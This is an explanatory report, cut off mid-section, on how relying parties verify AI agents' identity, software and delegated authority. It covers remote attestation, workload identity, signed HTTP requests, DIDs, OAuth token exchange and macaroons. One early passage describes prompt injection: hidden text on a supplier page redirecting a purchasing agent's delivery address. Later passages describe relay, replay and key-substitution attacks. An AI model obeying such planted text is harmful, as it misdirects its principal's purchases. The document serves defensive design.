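# Identity and capability attestation for software agents: what existing schemes verify and what they leave unverified

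## What there is to verify about a software agent

A software agent is a program that acts for a person or organization, its principal, by calling other computer systems. It may book a room, move money between accounts or place an order. The service that receives the agent's request over a network, called the relying party, has to decide whether to act on it, usually without being able to inspect the program that sent it. An attestation can help with that decision. It is a signed statement about the agent, or about the machine it runs on, that the relying party can check without having to trust the agent.

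Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on a large language model (LLM) to keep its storerooms full. When the stock list shows that nitrile gloves are running low, the agent reads a supplier's online catalogue and orders 400 boxes at $9 each, $3,600 in all, for delivery to the hospital's loading dock. The hospital's purchasing office lets the agent spend up to $5,000 per order. Another program receives the order at the supplier. If it accepts a false order, the supplier loses goods or faces a dispute, and if it refuses a genuine one, a hospital runs out of gloves.

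### Five questions about one order

The supplier can ask five different things about that message.

- Who sent this? The order has the hospital's name on it, but anyone can type a name.
- On whose authority? An agent that really belongs to the hospital may have no permission to buy anything, or permission to spend $5,000 and not $50,000.
- Running what software? The program may be the version that the hospital's IT department tested, or one that somebody altered last night.
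- With what ability? An authentic, authorized and unaltered agent can still confuse boxes with pallets.
- Doing what now? This particular order may be the purchase the hospital wanted, or the product of something odd that the agent read on the way to making it.

A good answer to one of these questions reveals little about the others. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of an organization that correctly identifies its agent, authorizes it and records its every action, even though someone replaced one of the agent's software dependencies with a compromised version the day before. The paper divides the problem slightly differently because it takes the perspective of the enterprise that runs the agents. Its list starts with whether the enterprise knows that an agent exists, since an agent that never presents itself is never checked. A supplier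 that has received an agent's order does not have this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups the matter under "traceable identity", the ability to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorization. It also asks model developers to signal material changes such as fine-tuning, so that the agent is attested again.

These questions predate language models. In the 1990s researchers and companies built mobile agents, programs that moved from one computer to another and kept running at each stop, for instance to compare prices on several shops' servers. A host that let in a stranger's program needed to know whose it was and what it might do there. General Magic's Telescript system, released in the mid-1990s, gave each agent an "authority", the person or company it represented, and a "permit" that limited its actions and use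 of resources. The agent's owner also had to worry about the host, since a dishonest one could read the agent's memory or rewrite its instructions before sending it on. The hospital's agent, by contrast, stays on computers that the hospital chose and sends out only messages, so the supplier avoids the danger of running foreign code but has no code to inspect.

### How an agent built on a language model acts

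A language model by itself turns text into more text. Engineers make it into an agent by adding a harness, a program that feeds the model its input and runs the tools it calls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step.

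In the case of the gloves, the harness first gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions that define its job) and the morning's stock list. The model outputs a request to open the supplier's catalogue, and the harness fetches the page and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then outputs a call to the ordering tool that specifies the quantity, price and delivery address. The harness turns this call into a network message, attaches the hospital's credentials and sends it.

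The hospital's instructions, the stock list and the web page all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its principal's orders from text that merely looks like an order. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in material that an LLM agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A catalogue page might contain a line, hidden from human visitors, telling purchasing agents to use a different delivery address. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, including 60 duplicate posts by a single actor. The count does not show how many agents obeyed, but it suggests that agents that read public pages will routinely encounter such text.

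### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A hospital that recorded the hash of its harness in March can therefore hash it again in October to check whether it has changed, without reading any code. A hash of code, configuration or data recorded for this purpose is called a measurement. Comparing measurements can show that something changed, but not whether the change was an attack or a routine update.

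Digital signatures use a pair of keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed since it was signed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that deal with other organizations, builds an agent's identity from such a key pair alone. Each agent's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key, and the agent signs every request. Without an agent's private key, nobody can use its identifier, because the signature would not match. But the identifier is a string of digits that does not show which organization, such as a hospital, the agent represents.

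A certificate supplies the missing name. It is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The supplier must then trust the authority, which in practice means storing the authority's public key in advance as a "trust anchor". Even with a certificate, a signature does not make the signed statement true. Reid and colleagues note that signing an activity log commits a company to the accuracy of its records but does not prove that the recorded actions took place.

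Many services instead use tokens, strings of data that a server issues after a login or an approval and that the client attaches to later requests. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry documents, contrasts bearer tokens with proof-of-possession tokens. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so someone who captures one can replay it. A proof-of-possession token works only with a private key, so a thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it. Each use requires a new signature over the request's method, address and time, and over a nonce, an unpredictable value used only once.

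### Attester, verifier and relying party

Keys and certificates verify names fairly well, but verifying the software on a remote machine is harder, because a tampered program can send back whatever answer the tamperer likes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for this problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document that defines roles and terms but does not prescribe a message format.

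The attester is the machine or program whose state is in doubt. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself that may include measurements of the software it has loaded. A verifier appraises this evidence by comparing the measurements with known-good reference values. It also relies on endorsements, in which a manufacturer typically vouches that the attester's hardware collects and signs claims properly. The verifier then produces an attestation result, and the relying party applies its own policy to that result to decide whether to rely on the attester. Within the attester, the part that measures must be separate from the part being measured, because otherwise an altered program could forge evidence about itself.

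With the order for gloves, the steps could run as follows.

1. The supplier receives the order and asks for evidence. It passes on a nonce from a verifier that it trusts.
2. On the hospital's server a protected component, such as a trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area of the computer), measures the harness and its configuration and signs the measurements together with the nonce.
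3. The supplier's system cannot interpret this evidence and does not need to. It forwards it to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the help of the chip maker's endorsement, compares the measurements with the reference values from the company that built the agent, confirms the nonce, and signs an attestation result.
5. The supplier checks the verifier's signature and applies its own rule, perhaps that any order above $1,000 needs a positive result.

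Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model. In their passport model, the hospital's server obtains the attestation result beforehand, keeps it, and shows it to one supplier after another, much as a traveller shows a passport at several borders. The supplier then doesn't have to contact the verifier for each order, but the result it receives is older. The nonce proves only that the evidence was signed after the verifier chose the nonce, and the attester's state can change immediately afterward. RFC 9334 accepts that some such race is always possible and leaves each party to decide how recent the evidence or result must be. The check-to-use gap is the time between verifying a fact and relying on it, and it exists for every credential that the supplier might accept.

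A positive result also does not amount to permission. The RFC gives the example of an enterprise that would want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a given make. Similarly, the supplier in step 5 knows that a known harness runs on sound hardware, but many other customers may run the same harness.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, argues that an agent's signed log of its actions is only a self-report, because if somebody swaps the model or disables a filter, the altered software can go on signing well-formed records. He proposes tying the record to evidence from the hardware. He combined the hash of an agent's recorded outcome with a fresh nonce and had a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip that stores measurements) sign both along with the platform's measurements. A simple verifier accepted the valid case, flagged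 a changed model measurement, treated a replayed signature as expired, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. In the hospital example, this would connect the glove order to the attested machine, whereas ordinary attestation covers only the machine. The trial used a software emulation of the chip on one workstation, a synthetic record, and a placeholder for the model's measurement, so it showed that the messages fit together but did not test how well real hardware would resist an attacker.

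### Two meanings of "capability"

Writers on agents use the word "capability" for two unrelated properties, and the supplier can lose money by confusing them. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that gives its bearer specific permissions. This sense goes back to Dennis and Van Horn in the 1960s, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) uses it for agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says an agent's token should specify the resource, the allowed operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval the action needs. The hospital's token might allow orders from this supplier of up to $5,000 each until the end of the month, and be non-transferable. In AI research, a capability is something a system is competent to do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks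 of agents, counts "business transactions" as a capability in this sense.

"Capability" can mean what an agent is permitted to do or what it is competent to do, so a purchasing agent can have the capability to buy in one sense and lack it in the other. The plainer words are "authority" for the first sense and "ability" for the second.

Suppose the supplier looks up the agent card, a machine-readable description that an agent publishes of its identity, address and skills, and finds "purchasing" among the skills. It would be natural to conclude that the agent may buy. But the hospital may have set the agent up to draft orders for a pharmacist to approve, in which case the ability is real and the authority is missing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a parallel example in a research agent that can construct a perfectly valid request to a broker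 although its permissions forbid it to place orders. The paper starts from a ceiling $A_d$ that the principal declares and derives from it the authority in force at time $t$, so that

$$A_{\text{eff}}^{(t)} \subseteq A_d$$

and neither the agent's skill nor its job title can enlarge either side. It separates out feasibility as well: an agent with the skill and the permission to order gloves still cannot get any from an empty warehouse.

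The supplier can also make the opposite mistake, which is easier to miss. It sees a valid token for orders of up to $5,000 and assumes that an agent trusted with that much money will reliably read a unit of sale correctly. The token's issuer set a spending limit and may never have tested whether the agent can do this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses an identity credential to establish who is acting and under what delegated authority, and a separate profile to make a bounded claim about reliability.

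### Four things an identity can refer to

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that an agent's identity can refer to, each with its own kind of document and lifespan, so the question "who sent this?" has several correct answers.

| Identity | In the hospital's case | Typical artifact | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights that generate the text | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining |
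| Configured agent | The purchasing set-up: system prompt, tools, persona | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
| Running workload | The one process that sent this order | Short-lived certificate or token | As long as the process runs, or less |
| Delegated grant | The purchasing office's permission to order | Access token | Whatever the grant states |

Two hospitals that rent the same model share a model identity, even if their agents behave differently. A model card, the usual document at this level, describes the training data, intended use and test results, but gives no cryptographic assurance that the model in service is the one described. The configured agent is easier to change than the model. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, since an attacker can inject text into the prompt or steal credentials without changing the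 weights. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. A workload identity, a short-lived credential given to one running program after a check of its host or platform, can distinguish one process from another. The delegated grant fits slightly awkwardly with the other three, as the survey acknowledges, because any of them can carry one. It is included because it can be traced to a principal with legal standing, whom the supplier can bill.

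The distinctions matter most when something goes wrong. If an intruder has altered the process on one server, the hospital can cancel that workload's credential and leave the other copies running. A mistake in the system prompt affects every copy the hospital runs, and a flaw in the weights affects other hospitals too. If the purchasing office withdraws its permission, the supplier should refuse the order even though the model, the configuration and the process have not changed. A supplier that wants to block "the agent" therefore has to know which of these to block.

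In practice, the supplier often has no way to choose. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat their agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that several programs use to call the same service. If the hospital uses shared keys, the supplier can tell that a program with the hospital's key ordered the gloves, but not whether that program was the purchasing agent or another script with the same key.

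## Checking who the agent is

The supplier has an order for 400 boxes of gloves with a hospital's name on it. Before it checks whether anyone at the hospital approved the purchase, it has to check whether the hospital's agent sent the message. In most schemes, the supplier gets the sender to sign something, ideally something that nobody could have signed in advance, and then finds out whose key made the signature.

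### Challenge and response

In its full form the check has five steps.

1. The supplier picks a nonce at random and sends it to the agent as a challenge. At 128 bits or more, the supplier will in practice never pick the same nonce twice.
2. The program that holds the agent's private key signs the nonce together with the supplier's address and the time. It returns the signature along with the agent's certificate.
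3. The supplier checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. A recording of an earlier exchange fails here, because it contains a different nonce.
4. The supplier checks who issued the certificate. If it doesn't know the issuer, it looks for a second certificate in which somebody else vouches for the issuer, and continues up the chain until it reaches a trust anchor that it has stored or runs out of certificates.
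5. The supplier checks that the certificate has not expired, that the issuer has not revoked it, and that the name in it belongs to a customer.

Leaving the supplier's address out of step 2 allows a fairly simple attack. A dishonest shop could open an order with the supplier in the hospital's name, receive the supplier's nonce, and wait for the hospital's agent to visit the shop's own site. The shop would then present the nonce to the agent as its own challenge and forward the signature to the supplier. If the agent also signs the address of the party it believes it is dealing with, the supplier finds the shop's address in the reply instead of its own and refuses.

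Passing all five steps proves that something in control of the private key has just answered, and that an issuer the supplier trusts had tied that key to the hospital's name. But the issuer may have made a mistake, or someone may have copied the key. The check also doesn't involve the language model. The harness or a program beside it does the signing, so the result is the same whatever the model has read.

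### Signed code in the 1990s

Software companies met the limits of this kind of proof thirty years ago, with programs downloaded from the web. Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer 3.0, could fetch small programs called ActiveX controls from a web page and run them on the visitor's computer. Many were ordinary machine code with access to the whole machine. Microsoft's safeguard was Authenticode, a system in which the publisher attaches a signature to the program file, and the browser checks the signature and shows the publisher's name. The publisher signs only once and isn't present when the browser checks the file, so Authenticode uses no challenge. When Microsoft (1996) announced the system that August, the certificate company VeriSign was selling signing certificates to individuals for $20 and to commercial publishers for $400.

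In June, Fred McLain, a Seattle programmer, posted a control called Exploder. Ten seconds after it loaded, it shut down Windows 95 and, on computers with power management, switched off the machine. In August he signed it with an individual's certificate from VeriSign. The certificate was real, the name on it was McLain's own, and nobody had altered the file.

Microsoft conceded in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) that Authenticode does not check whether a program is free of bugs or malicious code. Its purpose was to make publishers accountable. A user who knows the publisher can complain or take legal action, and Microsoft expected this to make publishers ship better code. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the victim notices the harm and still has the evidence. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* reports the critics' reply that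 Exploder's author made its behavior obvious, but a less candid author could have planted a virus and left no sign. A running control could even erase or edit the audit trail meant to identify its author.

After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate, the first it had revoked without the holder's consent. At first this changed little, because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check whether a certificate had been revoked, and McLain's page kept shutting down visitors' computers. Microsoft added the check in version 3.0.1. VeriSign could act only after the fact, and revocation protected only people whose browsers checked for it. Defenders of ActiveX still took the episode as proof that the system worked, since VeriSign had identified a hostile publisher and cut him off.

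A few years later, the issuer's own identity check failed. According to Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* on the case, VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates on January 29 and 30, 2001 to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. Both certificates had the name "Microsoft Corporation" in them, and VeriSign did not warn Microsoft until the middle of March. For about six weeks, the impostor could have signed a program that passed any check relying on VeriSign's certificates, without having to break the cryptography or steal Microsoft's key.

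Accountability is more useful to the glove supplier than it was to someone browsing the web in 1996. The holder of a $20 certificate was a stranger, but the hospital is a customer with an account, a contract and a delivery address, so the supplier knows whom to call if the order turns out badly. The supplier still can't tell from the hospital's signature whether the order is sensible, just as visitors to McLain's page couldn't tell from his name what the control would do.

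### Names for running programs: SPIFFE and SPIRE

Code signing identifies the publisher of a file, but thousands of people may be running copies of it. A hospital that wants to know which of its programs is calling its stock database needs names for running processes. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification for these names, called workload identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE issues each program a credential, usually a certificate containing a name, such as "purchasing agent", within the hospital's "trust domain". SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that SPIRE checks the machine and then the program before issuing the credential.

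A central SPIRE server issues identities, and a helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE's term for the helper is "agent", which is unrelated to agents that act for a principal.) When the helper starts, it first has to prove which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it fetches Amazon's identity document for that virtual machine and passes it to the server, which checks with Amazon that the document is valid. A hospital with its own hardware can instead use a key in the machine's security chip or a single-use join token. If the proof is valid, the server gives the helper a certificate, then sends it the registration entries for that machine. Each entry pairs a name with a set of "selectors", the properties that a program must have to receive that name.

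In the second check, the purchasing agent requests its credential from the helper over a local connection, without presenting a password. The helper identifies the calling process through the operating system's kernel and looks up facts about it, such as the user account it runs under, the location of its program file, or its service account in Kubernetes, a system for starting and managing programs. It then compares these facts with the registration entries and returns the matching certificate.

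With this arrangement, nobody has to put a secret in the agent's configuration. An intruder who copies the harness and all its files to a laptop gets nothing useful, because the laptop fails the first check. The credentials are short-lived, so a stolen one soon stops working, and SPIRE renews them automatically.

However, the check is only as strict as the selectors that someone at the hospital wrote. If the entry for the purchasing agent requires only a particular user account, every script that runs under that account can get the purchasing agent's name. If two hundred copies of the agent match one entry, they all receive the same name. A self-assessment of SPIFFE and SPIRE published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes the second check as covering how a workload "was provisioned onto the infrastructure". How a workload was provisioned does not change if it later receives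 malicious instructions.

SPIRE also works best where one organization controls the machines and the server. The supplier can accept the hospital's certificates only if it obtains the public keys of the hospital's SPIRE server and keeps them up to date. It could do this for a dozen large customers but would struggle to do it for every clinic that might order gloves.

### Signed requests on the open web

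Websites have long identified visiting programs by weaker signs. One is the User-Agent string, a line of text in which the program names itself. Anyone can enter a well-known agent's name there, so a site that relies on the string will admit impostors. Another is the network address, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers, so an address may show only which cloud a program runs on.

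Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google have designed a replacement, which they describe in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). It is usually called Web Bot Auth, after the working group developing it. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs parts of each request and adds three headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the key. The supplier fetches the key, checks the signature, and keeps the key for later requests. The address serves as the agent's identifier, so the supplier will still recognize the agent if the operator replaces its key.

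This approach is appealing because neither side has to arrange much beforehand. The supplier needs no account for the agent and no shared secret. A site that now searches its logs for a User-Agent string can search them for a name it can verify, and a proxy in front of the site can do the checking.

Meunier and Major say the signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. The protocol does not stop an operator with a bad reputation from switching to a new address. It is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. The supplier can therefore tell that today's order came from the same address as last month's, which is useful if last month's customer paid, but a first order from a domain registered yesterday also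 passes the check.

Unlike the response to a challenge, the signature can also be reused on a different request, which matters for purchases. An agent may sign as little as the site's domain name, with a recommended expiry of up to 24 hours. Suppose the hospital's agent signs a request for the glove catalogue this way and somebody reads the request in a proxy's logs. Until the signature expires, that person can attach the same headers to an order for 4,000 boxes, and the signature will verify because it covers neither the page nor the contents of the message. Meunier and Major recommend that agents which want narrower signatures also sign the method and the path. To protect the order itself, the agent has to add a hash of the message body and sign that too. Meunier and Major chose not to require the hash because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A supplier that takes orders can be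 stricter and respond to a domain-only signature by requiring a new one that covers a nonce the supplier chooses, which restores the challenge.

A supplier that looks up stored keys by their fingerprint alone can also accept a forged name, even though every signature it checks is valid. An attacker publishes a key at its own address and visits the supplier once, so that the supplier stores the key. Later the attacker signs an order with the same key but gives the address of the hospital's agent. The supplier finds the key by its fingerprint, confirms the signature, and credits the order to the hospital. The hospital cannot detect this, and changing its keys would not stop it, because the supplier never consults the hospital's address. The draft therefore requires verifiers to look up the address and the key as a pair.

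### Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials

A name in Web Bot Auth depends on a web address, which a hospital may lose if it moves its agent to another provider. Decentralized identifiers (DIDs), standardized by the World Wide Web Consortium, are meant to reduce that dependence. A DID is a string that anyone can look up to find a document listing its holder's public keys. The holder creates the DID without a certificate company, and the document may be stored on a blockchain or an ordinary website, depending on the type of DID. The proposals AgentDID and KYA-OS apply DIDs to agents.

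Since a DID is just a string, the agent also needs verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder of a DID. The hospital might sign one stating that the holder is its purchasing agent. When the agent places an order, it presents the credential. The supplier then looks up the DID, has the agent sign a challenge with the matching key, and checks the hospital's signature on the credential. The agent can collect credentials from several issuers, such as the hospital and an auditor, and show each supplier only the ones that supplier asks for.

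Portability is an advantage if the agent deals with many organizations and its owner sometimes changes providers. But a DID without credentials, like the hash-based identifiers in *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, does not give the supplier a name to bill. The name comes from whoever signed the credential, and the supplier still has to decide which issuers to believe and how to learn their keys. So only the creation of identifiers is decentralized, and trust in the names depends on issuers much as it did for VeriSign's customers.

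### Identifying a single conversation

The names discussed so far belong to a company, a key holder or a process. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for identifying individual instances of an AI system, which they define roughly as one user's conversation with it, such as a chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. If the supplier could tell instances apart, it could refuse the hijacked one and keep serving the others.

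The ID that Chan and colleagues describe consists of a unique identifier and attributes such as a link to the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, or the IDs of other instances that created this one. They illustrate the last attribute with a telephone scam in which a user starts an agent, which starts several more, perhaps at different AI companies, and each one calls victims through a telephone service. If the service has recorded every caller's ID, and each ID links to its parent, investigators can trace a fraudulent call back to the first agent. Investigators might also be able to do this with network addresses and a warrant, and Chan and colleagues concede that IDs may only save time in this case.

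An ID is worth checking only if it can withstand three attacks. Someone may alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encrypted connections deal with the first and signatures with the second. The third is the hardest to prevent, because that requires a reliable link between the ID and each output of the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other content.

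An ID that survives all three attacks may still contain false information. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card, which describes the system's properties and risks. A correct and unforgeable link to that document would have led the supplier to an outdated description. They also acknowledge that users can lend IDs to one another and can break the link between parent and child by copying the text of one conversation into another. Users who run models on their own computers have no company to issue them an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, with services still open to agents that have no ID. The proposal is more useful as an account of what an ID would need than as a scheme the supplier could adopt now.

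### The state of the standards

None of the standards work aimed specifically at agents is finished. The IETF publishes its proposals as Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which lapse after six months. An early account of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), was an individual draft that the IETF labeled as having no endorsement and no formal standing, and it has since expired. Meunier and Major posted its successor on September 1, 2026. The Web Bot Auth working group has adopted this draft and is developing it as a standard, but it can still change, so a supplier that builds on it today should expect to revise its code.

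The IETF's other groups are still deciding what their identifiers should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on the IETF's San Francisco meeting late in the year, where the group responsible for OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, met jointly with the group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE). Among other things, they discussed a long-standing imprecision in OAuth's client identifiers, which have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. This rarely caused trouble with conventional web applications, but when an agent starts a second agent to do part of its task, a service needs to know which of the two it is dealing with.

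In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began addressing agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names SPIFFE as one way to identify agents, along with several existing standards for access control. Most of the paper consists of basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware. The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which is the case the glove supplier faces.

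The paper drew around 650 responses by email, according to Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses as well. In September it outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and deploy software, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. On October 27 it published ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them as treating each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans to end the project with a practice guide containing worked examples from its laboratory.

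### Shared, borrowed and stolen credentials

Many organizations still run their agents on shared API keys, so the choice between these schemes does not yet matter for them. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for this practice from a 2026 industry survey, but the data are self-reported, so the figure is only a rough guide. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on the responses to the concept paper, gives no percentage but describes the same practice and says it persists because a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get an agent working.

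Agents carry their keys across networks and tools, and people leave copies in configuration files, notes and logs, often unencrypted. If somebody finds the hospital's key in a log, the supplier cannot distinguish that person's orders from the hospital's. The hospital can cancel the key, but every other program that uses it would stop working too, so the hospital has a reason to delay. NIST traces many serious security incidents over the years to lost or misused long-lived tokens, so the danger predates agents.

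The post also describes people who give agents their own usernames and passwords. This can be worse for the supplier than a shared key. If a hospital pharmacist lets the agent log in as herself, the supplier's records show that a person placed the order, and neither the supplier nor the hospital can later establish whether she or the agent did. The problem is hardest for consumer services, which don't control what software their customers use and may be unable to tell that an agent is present. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy.

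Businesses already have technical remedies. The hospital can give each agent its own credential that expires within hours or minutes, and replace bearer tokens with proof-of-possession tokens. These measures make theft harder and limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but they don't rule theft out. An intruder who controls the machine the agent runs on can have the agent's key sign anything without copying the key.

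A supplier may also find many senders behind one name even when nobody has been careless. Meunier and Major propose that an agent's provider own the key that signs its requests. If one company runs purchasing agents for 300 hospitals and signs for all of them from a single address, the supplier learns the company's name from the signature but has to get the hospital's name elsewhere. If one of those agents starts sending nonsensical requests, the supplier can either block the address and lose 300 customers or keep receiving the requests. Separate identifiers for each customer or each instance would solve this, but they raise privacy concerns.

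### The privacy objection

Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, warns that if an agent presents the same identifier everywhere, the companies it deals with can pool what each of them has seen. People may use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, to look for new work without their present clients finding out, or to manage an illness. An agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history does. A list of visited airline sites shows that someone wants to fly, while instructions to an agent might also reveal that the traveller has a particular medical condition, has little money, and is going to a job interview that must stay secret from an employer.

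Chan and colleagues, who favour IDs, raise several of the same concerns. The times and details of an instance's activities could identify its user even if the ID contains no name. If a company keeps a list linking IDs to user accounts, a thief may steal it or a government may force the company to hand it over. Services might also start ranking users by what their agents have done and unfairly turn some away.

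Defenders of identification reply, fairly, that a service can identify an agent without identifying the person behind it. Web Bot Auth does not authenticate human users. When a provider signs for all its customers from one address, the signature does not distinguish one customer from another, which frustrated the supplier discussed earlier but protects the shopper. Chan and colleagues also propose showing different attributes to different parties and reserving the most revealing ones, such as a user's identity, for high-stakes uses. Flanagan accepts that identifying the software need not identify its user, but she worries that the further information that services exchange to trust an agent may do so anyway, as happened when advertisers learned to track people across websites.

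One compromise is for an agent to use a different identifier at each service, with only its provider able to connect them. A shop could still recognize a returning agent and block a bad one, but two shops could not tell from the identifiers that they had dealt with the same agent. Chan and colleagues hoped that several services could report a malfunctioning agent under the same ID, but with separate identifiers the provider would have to match the reports. Fewer parties could trace a person, though the provider still could, and its list of linked identifiers is what a thief or a government would want.

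How strong the objection is depends on the principal. The hospital has little to lose by naming itself, because the supplier needs its name and address for the invoice and delivery. A stable identifier poses a real risk to someone who sends an agent to compare prices for a medicine, and the pharmacy doesn't need it to show a price. Chan and colleagues' advice to concentrate on payments and contact with people fits both cases fairly well. Flanagan adds that even for payments, a service can often verify that an agent is authorized to act without learning who authorized it.

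## Checking what the agent was authorized to do

The supplier now knows that the hospital's agent sent the order, but the hospital may run one agent that buys and another that only compares prices. Before it ships 400 boxes of gloves, the supplier needs evidence of a delegation, meaning that someone at the hospital passed this agent the authority to buy.

### Access tokens and scopes

Most web services handle delegation with OAuth 2.0. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who wants an online calendar to read her itinerary from an airline, even while she is offline. OAuth lets her permit this without giving the calendar her airline password.

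1. The agent asks the supplier's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, for permission to order on the hospital's account.
2. The server has a purchasing officer at the hospital log in and shows her what the agent wants as a list of scopes. A scope is a short label for a class of actions, such as "read prices" or "create orders".
3. If she agrees, the server issues an access token for those scopes, with an expiry time.
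4. The agent attaches the token to its order. The supplier's ordering system checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scopes include creating orders.

A valid token shows that someone with a login for the hospital's account approved this class of action. It shows little about the particular order, since the "create orders" permission covers both gloves and wheelchairs.

The token should also show who is acting, which the supplier cannot tell when an agent logs in with a person's password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that identify both the person and the agent. Such a token is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a list of named fields, called claims, that the server signs. The "sub" (subject) claim names the purchasing officer, and the "act" (actor) claim names the agent.

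An agent can get a token of this kind through token exchange, which the IETF standardized as RFC 8693. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, the agent presents its own credential and the officer's original token, and the authorization server issues a new token naming both. If the purchasing agent leaves the delivery arrangements to a logistics agent, the logistics agent can make another exchange. The resulting token still has the officer in "sub", but the logistics agent is now in "act", with the purchasing agent nested inside that claim as the previous actor. Each exchange should narrow the permissions, a rule known as scope attenuation. With OAuth, the supplier has to trust the authorization server to apply that rule, and an agent that wants to delegate only part of its authority has to ask the server for a narrower token.

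### Macaroons

A capability token can avoid that trip. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. The design uses HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or feasibly work back from the value to the key.

Suppose the supplier holds a secret key $K$ and issues the hospital a macaroon with a random identifier $n$. It computes

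$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n)$$

and sends the hospital $n$ and $s_0$, which together give full use of the account. The purchasing office wants its agent to spend no more than $5,000 per order. It writes this restriction, called a caveat, as $c_1$ and uses $s_0$ as the key:

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$$

The agent receives $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. It then gives part of the job to a helper program that should buy only nitrile gloves, so it adds a second caveat, $c_2$:

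$$s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

The helper receives $n$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$. When the helper places an order, the supplier starts from $K$, recomputes all three values, compares the last with $s_2$, and checks the order against both caveats. The $3,600 order for gloves passes, and a $6,000 one fails.

If the helper deletes $c_2$ to buy something else, the supplier's calculation ends at $s_1$. The helper has only $s_2$, and to get $s_1$ from it, the helper would have to recover an HMAC key from its output. The helper can easily add a third caveat, using $s_2$ as the key.

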